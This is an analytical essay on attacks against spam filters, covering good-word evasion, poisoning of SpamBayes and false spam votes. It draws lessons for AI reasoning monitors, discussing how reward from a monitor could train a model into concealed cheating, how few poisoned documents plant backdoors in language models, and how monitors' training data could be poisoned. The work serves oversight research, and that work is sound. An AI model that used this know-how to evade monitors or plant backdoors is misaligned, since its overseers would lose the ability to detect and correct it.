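Modern neural filters take account of word order and context, so a list of unrelated good words might fool them less. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested this on filters built from two older language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They chose the good words by attacking a simpler filter, without feedback from the neural ones. One set had 11 words, including "enrononline", from the emails of the energy company Enron. The other had 23 words from a linguistics mailing list.

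The effect depended on where the words appeared. The filters missed all the spam when the words came at the start of the message, and between 27% and 53% of it when they came after the first sentence. That range covers both bare word lists and versions written out as sentences. Words at the end of the message usually made only a small difference.

The 100% figure is probably due more to the set-up than to language models. The filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so words added at the start could push most or all of the sales pitch past the cutoff. The results for words added after the first sentence are harder to dismiss, although the cutoff may have contributed to them too. Tang and Li also point out that a reader who opens an email and sees a string of irrelevant words will probably delete it, so adding words at the start, which worked best against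 the filters, is also worst for sales.

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, gave the attacker some feedback. They trained six neural filters on the Enron emails and used one of them, a recurrent network, to score how suspicious each word was. They then replaced the chosen words, 3% of the total, with a placeholder that the filters did not recognise. They also tried two other ways of choosing words. One used the weights that a network learns to give each word when it decides what to pay attention to, and the other measured how much the recurrent network's prediction changed without the word. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

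| Filter | No attack | Words chosen by spam score | By attention weight | By effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 99.1 | 76.3 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 81.2 |
| Recurrent network | 98.6 | 55.4 | 86.7 | 82.5 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 81.1 | 84.2 | 74.9 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 55.4 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 88.6 |

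The filters were within two percentage points of each other before the attack and up to 33 points apart afterwards. The recurrent network did very badly when the attacker used the network's scores, but so did DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model from which the attacker got no feedback.

The most accurate filter was also the most resistant under two of the three ways of choosing words, so Lowd and Meek's result does not mean that accurate filters are fragile in general. Together, these experiments suggest that a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack. Tang and Li reached a similar view when a second round of training made their filters generally more accurate but sometimes easier to fool.

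The most damaging attack in Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests removed the most suspicious words from a spam email, which may then no longer sell anything. They acknowledge that it is hard to check whether an altered email still counts as spam. Replacing the same words with synonyms kept more of the meaning but left every filter at least 93% accurate. Adding a legitimate sentence, which is closest to the old good word attack, lowered the accuracy of five filters by between 0.1 and about 7 percentage points. The published figures for the sixth filter, a convolutional network, appear to be in the wrong rows. Swapping letters inside suspicious words lowered accuracy further, to between 73% and 90%, and a person could probably still read many of the words.

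Hotoğlu and colleagues also tested the filters on 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails written by GPT-3.5. DistilBERT classified 71% of them correctly, and the other five filters got between 32% and 46% right, which is worse than chance. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) cites a milder result, in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. Hotoğlu and colleagues' test is closer to drift than to evasion, because the emails were in a style new to filters trained on Enron-era mail, and nobody had written them to beat a particular filter.

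Filters that people use have similar problems. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested phone apps, online services and publicly available models on spam text messages. They sent messages to the phone apps from a new SIM card so that the apps could not rely on the sender's reputation. Every system missed more than 5% of unaltered spam, although researchers often report catching more than 99% in the laboratory. All did worse on altered messages, including ones with changes that a reader can't see.

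### Who could get feedback from a reasoning monitor

If the pattern in the spam experiments also holds for reasoning monitors, the amount of feedback an attacker gets should matter more than how clever the attacker is. An outside user and a training run would get very different amounts of feedback.

An outside user can learn from refusals but controls only the prompt. Changing one word of the prompt may change the whole chain of thought or leave the relevant parts unchanged. The user would therefore struggle to produce two chains of thought that differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so each query should reveal less than it did in Lowd and Meek's attacks. The provider can also suspend an account that keeps triggering the monitor, or flag requests without telling the user. Users who share what they learn would weaken these protections.

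A training run has none of these limits if the monitor's verdict is part of the reward. For example, a run of 1,000 steps that samples 500 chains of thought at each step receives 500,000 verdicts, about seven times the most that any of Lowd and Meek's good word attacks used.

Two theoretical papers describe when this feedback would teach a model to evade the monitor. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, considers an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average than following it, further training can make the agent better at avoiding detection. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, separates tasks by difficulty in a mathematical model. On tasks the system is confident it can solve, a penalty for detected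 cheating can restore honest work. On other tasks, the system switches to concealed cheating if concealment reduces its reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating still earns more than honest work. This condition is close to the one for the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game.

Monitors that score well on average can fail when the reasoning text is adversarial. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that the danger arises when that text is the main clue. Average scores come from tests such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which measures misses and false alarms on 3,010 prepared examples. Such a test can show which monitor is better on text that hasn't been adapted to evade it, much as Lowd and Meek's first comparison favoured maximum entropy. The spam results give little reason to expect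 the same ranking once a model has trained against the monitors.

Email providers can't stop spammers from opening accounts and testing messages on them, but AI developers can choose not to reward a model for passing its monitor. This removes the direct feedback, though the less obvious kinds of training pressure that Korbak and colleagues describe would remain.

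## Poisoning the data a filter learns from

Many filters keep training on new mail, so spammers can also poison the training data by sending messages that teach the filter to let spam in or block legitimate mail.

An attacker can try to get spam through a filter by first getting suspicious words into messages that the filter accepts as ham. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The same words can make a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the harmless one is ham, it may later deliver the pitch.

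An attacker can make a filter block legitimate email, or ham, by sending spam that also contains ordinary words. When the filter learns that these messages are spam, it also wrongly learns that the ordinary words are signs of spam. The attacker may want to make users give up on the filter or to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

### Early experiments

Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested the second kind of attack in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. Graham-Cumming reports that in two tests the filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%. In the first test, the share of legitimate mail among blocked messages about doubled, from 16% to 33%. Stern, Mason and Shepherd suggested ignoring common words, or treating a word as neutral if an attacker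 could easily guess that the recipient uses it.

Graham-Cumming tried to get spam past a filter by lowering the scores of real spam words. A word's spam score depends on how often it appears relative to all the spam the filter has trained on, so Graham-Cumming sent spam messages that each contained a single made-up word, which made the real spam words look rarer. The filter trained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. After 341,700 one-word messages, the share of spam it caught had fallen from 99.80% to just under 97%, or about 3,400 extra messages for each additional spam delivered. The filter also became slightly better at recognising ham. Deleting rare words from the filter's records would have stopped the attack. Graham-Cumming concluded in February 2006 that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

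Five months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) described an attack that took much less effort. POPFile counted every repetition of a word, so a spam message that repeated an ordinary word 1,000 times could get through. When the user marked the message as spam, as POPFile encouraged, POPFile would add 1,000 to that word's spam count. Guillion and Graham-Cumming chose the repeated words to match a short, friendly email that POPFile was almost certain was ham. After the user corrected three such spam messages, POPFile blocked that email. Sending three messages is practical, though a limit on how many times POPFile counts a word in one message would prevent the attack.

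### How the SpamBayes attacks worked

The best-known poisoning experiments followed in 2008, when Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's mail. They also assumed that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and that attack messages are always correctly labelled as spam in the training data.

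SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on the share of spam and the share of ham that contain it:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are how many of each contain the word $w$. SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value, then combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message. With the standard settings, it labels a message ham if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

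Suppose an inbox has 2,500 spam and 2,500 ham messages, and a supplier's name appears in two of the spam messages and 20 of the ham. Ignoring the adjustment for rare words, the name scores 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is ham. A rival who wants to block the supplier's bid sends 300 spam messages containing the name. The name now appears in 302 of 2,800 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.93.

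The same attack raises a common word's score much less. A word that appears in 100 spam and 1,000 ham messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.26. The names and jargon that identify a particular email are rare, so they are the easiest words to poison.

The attacker doesn't have to guess the email exactly. If the rival leaves the supplier's name out of the 300 messages, the name's score falls only from 0.09 to 0.08, so missing a word weakens the attack only slightly. Including a word that isn't in the email does little harm to the attack either, because it doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message. The best strategy is therefore to include every word that the target might contain. An attacker who knows something about the target can use a focused attack, made of words likely to appear in it, while one who knows only the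 language can send a whole dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues tested the dictionary attack on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, each made up of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, which made it useless to most people. These messages were about 1% of the training mail but a far larger share of the text. When attack messages were 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined. A filter could refuse to train on such long messages, but attackers could then send shorter ones.

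The focused attack needed less text. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack messages changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails when the attacker had guessed 30% of their words. A well-informed attacker could remove the target from the inbox 90% of the time. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) later applied a similar idea to online elections, where an attacker could silently suppress emails from the voting system.

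### Two defences

Nelson and colleagues' more successful defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter with the message and another without it, then tests both on mail with known labels. If the filter trained with the message makes clearly more errors, the defence discards the message. In a small first test, the defence caught every dictionary attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

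In a larger test by Barreno and colleagues, the defence again caught every dictionary attack message, but it also discarded about 3% of ordinary mail. With no attack under way, the defence lowered the share of ham that the filter labelled correctly from 97% to 95%. It raised the share of spam labelled correctly from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some ordinary spam had been making the filter less accurate. Training took about 100 times as long, although nobody had optimised the code. They also warned that the defence might reject new kinds of spam that the filter needs to learn.

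It did much worse against focused attacks. These are the shares of target emails that still reached the recipient as ham when attack messages made up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000:

| Share of the target's words guessed | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

A focused attack targets one future email, which may be unlike any of the mail in the test. The defence therefore discarded only a quarter of the attack messages, even when they contained every word of the target email.

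The other defence changed the thresholds instead of the poisoned scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam together, so Nelson and colleagues thought spam might still score higher than ham. They trained the filter on half the mail and used the other half to set new thresholds. SpamBayes then never labelled ham as spam. But even when attack messages were only 1% of the mail, it labelled almost all spam "unsure", which would have left users to sort that mail themselves.

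### False votes at large email providers

Large providers also learn from their users' reports. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Gmail relied heavily on people clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", which many rarely or never did. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training data could include most copies of it as ham, even if every report is honest.

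Spammers did lie, however, by using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on spam, so that the computers sending it could continue for longer. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably taking part. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter in this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

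Graham-Cumming's verdict fits the one-word attack well, but the later evidence only partly supports it. The dictionary attack was practical because it took 101 messages, but one defence caught them all. The focused attack was practical for anybody who knew roughly what they wanted to block, and neither defence worked well against it. The campaigns against Gmail show that some spammers considered poisoning worth a large effort more than a decade after the verdict. They are weaker evidence that poisoning worked, because Bursztein does not report how much extra spam got through.

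Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. He also recommends running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see what has changed, and launching it only if it correctly classifies a carefully chosen set of attacks and normal messages.

### Poisoned language models

More clean mail dilutes an attack on SpamBayes. The filter scores a word by comparing the shares of messages that contain it, so an attacker needs ten times as many messages to move the score by the same amount in an inbox ten times as large. Language models learn from far more text than any spam filter, much of it from the public web, and researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text.

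In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from UK AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model would write gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

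The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as it did with 1,000.

Anthropic cautions that writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and that more harmful ones may be harder to plant. It also considers getting documents into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number needed. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text planted in public comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. At that rate, an attacker would need to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation.

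Some people are already trying to spoil training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that opponents of AI use against the programs that collect web text. They found output from these tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. One page had also reached FineWeb, a published training set. Two thirds of the code samples from one tool contained errors, yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of quality filters, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check a document's form, so they missed errors in the code's content.

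Planted behaviour can also survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harmful action in models, then trained them as agents. With 0.1% of the initial training text poisoned, the largest model took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% of prompts with another. It almost never did so without a trigger, and it scored about the same as a clean model on ordinary tests.

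The evidence on larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over another, and later clean training removed more of it in larger models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences deactivated a backdoor from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. A behaviour with a rare trigger may survive better because ordinary training seldom triggers it, but these experiments differ in too many ways to show whether this is so.

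### Where bad data could enter a reasoning monitor

These results suggest that a monitor could learn from bad data through its fine-tuning examples, its reviewers' labels, users' appeals or the web text used to train its underlying language model.

A developer who fine-tunes a monitor on past transcripts is in much the same position as an organisation that retrains SpamBayes on its own mail. Outside users influence those transcripts, and the monitored model writes most of them. If Souly and colleagues' result holds for monitors, adding more clean transcripts would give little protection against a few hundred poisoned ones.

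Reviewers' labels are probably the most likely source of trouble, because they can be wrong even without an attacker. People mostly review runs the monitor has flagged. If the developer treats every unflagged run as innocent, any misbehaviour the monitor missed enters the training data as an example of good behaviour, just as unreported spam could enter Gmail's data as legitimate mail. The developer could estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of unflagged runs.

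Appeals would let attackers cast false votes. If a successful appeal against a blocked request becomes an "innocent" label, people with many accounts have a reason to appeal in bulk. Bursztein's limits on each user's contribution should help, as should a human check before any appeal enters the training data.

Even a monitor that works only from written instructions relies on a language model that learned from the web. The monitored model probably learned from much of the same text. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training collection and all of those in two others. The same planted documents could therefore affect both models, even if the models were built by different companies.

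Developers would quickly notice a poisoned monitor that flagged far too many innocent runs, though they might respond by ignoring it, much as email users switch off a bad filter. A monitor that had learned to pass one narrow kind of misbehaviour would be harder to notice. Testing it on a fixed set of transcripts would probably not reveal the problem unless the set included that kind of misbehaviour. Reject On Negative Impact missed most focused attacks for the same reason.

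*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes defences that remove suspicious examples before training, limit their influence during training, or use a small clean dataset to look for poisoned models afterwards. Removing the examples beforehand is difficult because so few can be enough to poison a model. If 250 documents can plant a behaviour and an attacker gets 2,500 into the data, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend paying attention to where training text comes from, and restricting what an agent can do or asking a person to confirm risky actions. Those restrictions would still work if both the agent and its monitor had learned from poisoned data.

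## How fast spammers changed tactics: fifteen years of collected spam

Laboratory attacks only show what spammers could do to a filter, so researchers have used archives of old spam to measure tactic turnover, the rate at which spammers actually drop old techniques and take up new ones. The largest archive comes from spam traps, email addresses that nobody uses for real correspondence, so everything they receive is spam.

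Most of these studies use SpamAssassin, an open-source filter built around hand-written rules, to recognise spammers' techniques. Each rule checks for one sign of spam, such as a misspelling of "Viagra" or a subject line in capitals, and adds to the score of any message that matches. Researchers can run the filter on old mail and count how often each rule matches in each month.

### Extinction and coexistence

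Pu and Webb did this in 2006 with 495 SpamAssassin tests. They called a technique extinct if its share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero during the study, and coexistent if it kept a steady share to the end despite the filters. They called it complex if its share fluctuated a lot or mixed several patterns. Irwin and Friedman (2008), in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the exercise on 169,274 messages that reached South African mail servers between July 2003 and August 2007. These are the shares of techniques in each group:

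| Group | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistent | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies classed about half of the techniques as extinct, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own. Their formula counts a technique as extinct if it is missing from the final month, unless its share had fluctuated strongly before then. It also counts techniques that hardly ever appeared. Irwin and Friedman had about 3,400 messages a month, compared with Pu and Webb's 39,000, so a rare technique could easily be missing from the final month by chance.

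The shares of coexistent and complex techniques differ much more, perhaps because the line between steady and fluctuating is arbitrary. Irwin and Friedman chose their line after looking at their results. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which included only 383 of the older version's 795 tests.

### Six filters on twelve years of spam

Filters also changed during these years, so Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated from 2002 to 2009, on the same 2.2 million spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected with spam traps since 1998. Guerra and colleagues turned off rules that consult outside information such as blacklists, because many of the old lists no longer exist. Their results therefore concern only how spammers wrote and formatted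 their messages.

For each message, Guerra and colleagues found the release that matched the most rules. Every release except the oldest, which had no predecessor to be compared with, did best on spam from the year before it came out. Version 3.2.0, released in January 2007, was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from 2006 but under 30% from 2007. They concluded that spammers began to drop their tactics as soon as a release detected them.

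That may be right, but the pattern would look much the same even if spammers had not known about SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for spam they have already seen, so a new release fits the previous year's spam best.

The traps also changed. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013) examined the same archive after it had grown to 5.1 million messages. It reports that one trap had a catch-all address that received more and more spam, mostly duplicates, until Guenter disabled it after 2006. Losing that trap may explain some of version 3.2.0's sudden decline. Guerra and colleagues themselves noticed that the spam of 2006 had peculiarities that soon disappeared.

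Guerra and colleagues have stronger evidence that old tactics survive. In 2010, the newest filter release did best on 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the other 40%. Version 3.2.0 alone was best for more than 15%. They think some spammers were using old bulk-mail software or still believed old tricks worked. They suggest combining old and new filters, because a filter that learns only the latest spam could let the older kinds back in.

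### What spammers did after detection

Guerra and colleagues also compared how common each technique was before and after SpamAssassin had a rule for it. Most techniques became rarer, but some became much more common. These are some of the largest changes:

| Technique | Year of the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
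| Invalid date | 2002 | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ending in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Drugs mentioned in the sender's name | 2009 | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer gives a numeric address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

The techniques that vanished were mostly mistakes and habits that were easy to change, such as wrong dates and writing in capitals. Spammers could fix these without weakening the sales pitch. Five of the ten techniques that grew most involve the name a computer gives when it connects to a mail server. The names were typical of home computers, which spammers increasingly hijacked to send their mail. Changing the name was probably harder than rewriting a subject line, and spammers may have cared more about the supply of hijacked computers than about avoiding the filter's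 rule. This fits the theory of Dalvi and colleagues that a filter should rely on features that are hard to change.

SpamAssassin's rules sometimes appeared too late to have started a technique's decline. Spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words rose in 2003 and began to decline slowly at the end of that year. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to detection, but the SpamAssassin rules they point to did not appear until 2004, so if filters caused the decline, other filters must have started it.

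*Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes two HTML tricks that hid words from Hotmail's filter. One replaced ordinary letters with their numeric codes, which is easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely do it. It appeared in 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003, but spammers had abandoned it by 2004, shortly after Hotmail and others began to detect it. The other trick broke up words with HTML comments or tags, which can be done in many ways, some of them hard to detect. Its share rose from 7% to 15% over the same period. Both tricks served the same purpose against the same filter, so comparing them gives better evidence of adaptation than the decline of a single technique would.

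### Four kinds of spam

A message can also be classified by which filters catch it. Guerra and colleagues recorded whether each of the six releases would have blocked each message, then used a clustering algorithm to group messages with similar records. It found four groups. The last six columns give the percentage of each group that each year's release caught:

| Group | Share of spam | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
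|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic spam | 41% | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Caught from 2007 | 36% | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Never caught reliably | 11% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |

Guerra and colleagues think the classic group consists of messages with familiar signs such as an undisguised "Viagra". This group was the most common until about 2004 and still made up about 20% of spam in 2010. The group that SpamAssassin caught from 2007 then became the most common. The content rules missed most of it for more than two years, although SpamAssassin users also had its blacklists and statistical filter. Three years after the rules started catching it, this group still made up almost half of all spam.

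The group that only the 2009 release caught stayed below 10% of spam every year until 2007, when it began to grow. The group that no release caught reliably fell below 10% in 2001 and had mostly disappeared before 2002. Guerra and colleagues take this as a sign that developers concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least about 10% of the total. So few groups provide only weak evidence, but developers with limited time would plausibly work on the most common spam first. If so, a spammer with an unusual technique might evade the filter for as long as few others copied it.

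### How long rules survived

The rule lists in each release give another measure of turnover. Guerra and colleagues report how many rules each release contained and how many were new, and the difference is the number kept from the previous release. The July 2003 release had 591 rules, 283 of them new, so it kept 308 of the 655 rules from October 2002.

The gaps between releases ranged from 9 to 29 months, so the raw shares are hard to compare. If a share $s$ of the rules survives for $m$ months, and rules disappear at a steady rate, then $s^{12/m}$ would survive for a year. This gives the last column:

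| Interval | Months | Rules kept | Share kept | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2002 to July 2003 | 9 | 308 of 655 | 47% | 37% |
| July 2003 to June 2004 | 11 | 276 of 591 | 47% | 44% |
| June 2004 to June 2005 | 12 | 341 of 463 | 74% | 74% |
| June 2005 to January 2007 | 19 | 269 of 500 | 54% | 68% |
| January 2007 to June 2009 | 29 | 383 of 636 | 60% | 81% |

At the early rate, half the rules would be gone in about eight months, compared with more than three years at the latest rate. Spammers may have changed their techniques more slowly over time, but developers may also have learned to write more durable rules or spent less time removing old ones. Developers also have reasons to remove a rule that still catches spam, for example if it blocks too much legitimate email.

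A single rule can survive for a long time in plain view. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), a blog post by a SpamAssassin developer, follows a rule that recognised the strings of characters some bulk-mail software used to separate the parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of the developers' spam collection and none of their ham. It became public in May 2004, when a contributor submitted it, and came out in version 3.0.0 that September. (Guerra and colleagues date this release to June. Using September changes the yearly figures on either side of it to 52% and 67%, but rules still survive longer in later years.)

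The rule worked about as well as before until the release, then declined very slowly, and it still caught a good portion of spam in May 2005. If spammers had been reading SpamAssassin's public code, it should have stopped working by the summer. The developer suspected that many spammers used pirated software and could not get updates, or that they cared much more about getting past the filters of a large provider like AOL.

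### Was spam's volatility a myth?

In January 2004, Terry Sullivan told a conference at MIT that the volatility of spam was a myth. According to a summary by Guerra and colleagues, he recorded which SpamAssassin rules matched each of 2,500 messages, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of rules that accounted for most of the differences between messages. One combination accounted for 70% of the variation and stayed the same over time, while another that did change accounted for only 16%.

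The messages came from about 12,000 that Juntunen (2004) had saved since late 2000. Juntunen wrote to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list that the result showed spam changes much more slowly than people think. But in *Review of Gordon Cormack's Study of Spam Detection*, Zdziarski (2004) concluded from the same talk that spam evolves over months, and added that other tests showed a major shift every four to six months.

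Sullivan's method probably understates turnover, because all the rules came from one version of SpamAssassin, and a fixed set of rules can't detect a trick that none of them describes. Still, Sullivan's result is compatible with the high extinction rates. If half of all techniques disappear at a steady rate over 50 months, only about 1.4% disappear in any one month, so spam can look almost the same from month to month and very different after four years.

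Different parts of spam also change at different speeds. Some domain names lasted only very briefly, and Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) recorded one that appeared in spam two minutes after its registration. A spam campaign usually lasted about a week, according to Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006). Wang and colleagues sorted the Spam Archive into ten topics and found that "business news" was the most common until 2004. By mid-2013 the leading topic had changed eleven times, ending with fake messages about people's online accounts. Sullivan measured how messages were constructed, which changes more slowly than any of these.

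Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested how much these changes affect a filter. They trained it on one month of mail and tested it on a later month, then repeated this with older and older training mail. They measured error as the chance that a random spam message would get a lower spam score than a random ham message. In one person's mailbox, training mail about ten months older raised the error from roughly 0.015% to 0.025%, a difference within the margin of uncertainty. In another, training mail six or seven months older raised the error from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2%, which is several times worse but still small. The filter did much worse when it could read only the message bodies, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers changed the body faster than the headers.

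They also found that updating the spam but not the ham in the training data made the filter block much more legitimate mail. The filter had learned to tell new messages from old ones, using clues such as dates and server names. Removing those clues largely solved the problem.

By contrast, Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that spammers adapted within a week when Hotmail deployed some techniques that had worked well on years of stored mail. Unlike a private mailbox, Hotmail gave spammers a huge number of inboxes and accounts on which to test their messages. How fast spammers change tactics therefore seems to depend on how much they can gain by beating a particular filter and how easily they can get feedback from it.

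It is less clear that spammers made lasting progress. Cormack's team tested old and new filters on old and new mail, and found that the age of the mail made no material difference to the filters' performance. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman could not tell whether spam was getting harder to catch or spammers were just rotating their techniques. *Vintage Spam Recipes* (Hines, 2009) describes spammers returning to an old technique. They had largely stopped hiding messages in HTML attachments after security companies focused on blocking the practice, but resumed it after working through other techniques.

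### Image spam

The biggest change for text filters came when spammers put the sales pitch in a picture. The recipient saw an advertisement, but the filter could read only some harmless or random words. An image can hide the whole pitch from a text filter, whereas adding good words only outweighs a pitch that the filter can still read.

According to the security company Kaspersky, spammers first tried varied images in 2003 and 2004 but found it too demanding to generate a different one for each message. They relied instead on HTML tricks, and then on sending mail faster than filters could react. By 2006, most filters could react quickly, and image spam became popular. A Microsoft spam analyst recalls in *Today is my 8-year anniversary of fighting spam* (2012) that the 2006 outbreak was far larger than any earlier campaign the analyst had seen.

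Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe how spammers and email providers responded to each other. Spammers first linked to images on the web, so providers blocked most of them. Spammers then put the images inside the messages. Each image was identical across millions of emails, so providers built filters that recognised copies. In response, spammers randomly changed each image, and some cut it into pieces that fitted together only when the recipient opened the email. Software that reads text in images was too slow to run on mail servers and probably not accurate enough.

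The Spam Archive shows hardly any of this. Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of its messages in any year had image attachments. They may have missed images that spammers linked to or embedded in other ways, or the traps may have received a different mix of spam than Microsoft's customers did. Either way, an archive can miss much of a change that people running filters considered the largest in years.

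Image spam, which moved the message out of the text and into an image, later declined as filters adapted. The equivalent of image spam for a reasoning monitor would be a model whose reasoning no longer appears in the visible text.

### Machine-written spam

Since 2022, spammers have changed how they write faster than they have changed what they try to do. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the security company Barracuda, describes a study it carried out with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago on emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and assumed that people had written everything sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They could then estimate the false positive rate by counting how many of those older emails the detectors flagged.

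By April 2025, language models were writing 51% of spam and 14% of the emails in business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Xintian Tina Wang, 2025) reports that spammers mainly used the models to correct their language and to test different versions of a message. Most of the emails still relied on old tactics such as urgency and pressure. A study that counted only tactics could have missed the shift to language models entirely, even though it happened within two and a half years and would have shown up in the wording.

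Any defence that looks for copies of known spam has trouble when attackers can easily vary what they send. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes malicious files that do the same thing but each look unique, which makes blocklists and earlier sightings less useful. Personalisation also takes less effort now. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers automatically searched the web for information about 7,700 people and sent each a tailored email. Nearly three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing, whether a person or a language model had written the generic version.

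Spammers could now use the same automated searches to look for good words for each inbox, which was too much work for bulk spammers in 2004. This is a forecast, because the phishing experiment measured clicks, not evasion.

### Why the causes are hard to establish

Spam traps record what spammers sent and when, but not why they changed it. A technique might disappear because filters caught it, its users retired or went to prison, or a new version of their software no longer produced it. Fawcett describes a scam that faded quickly after police arrested the people behind it.

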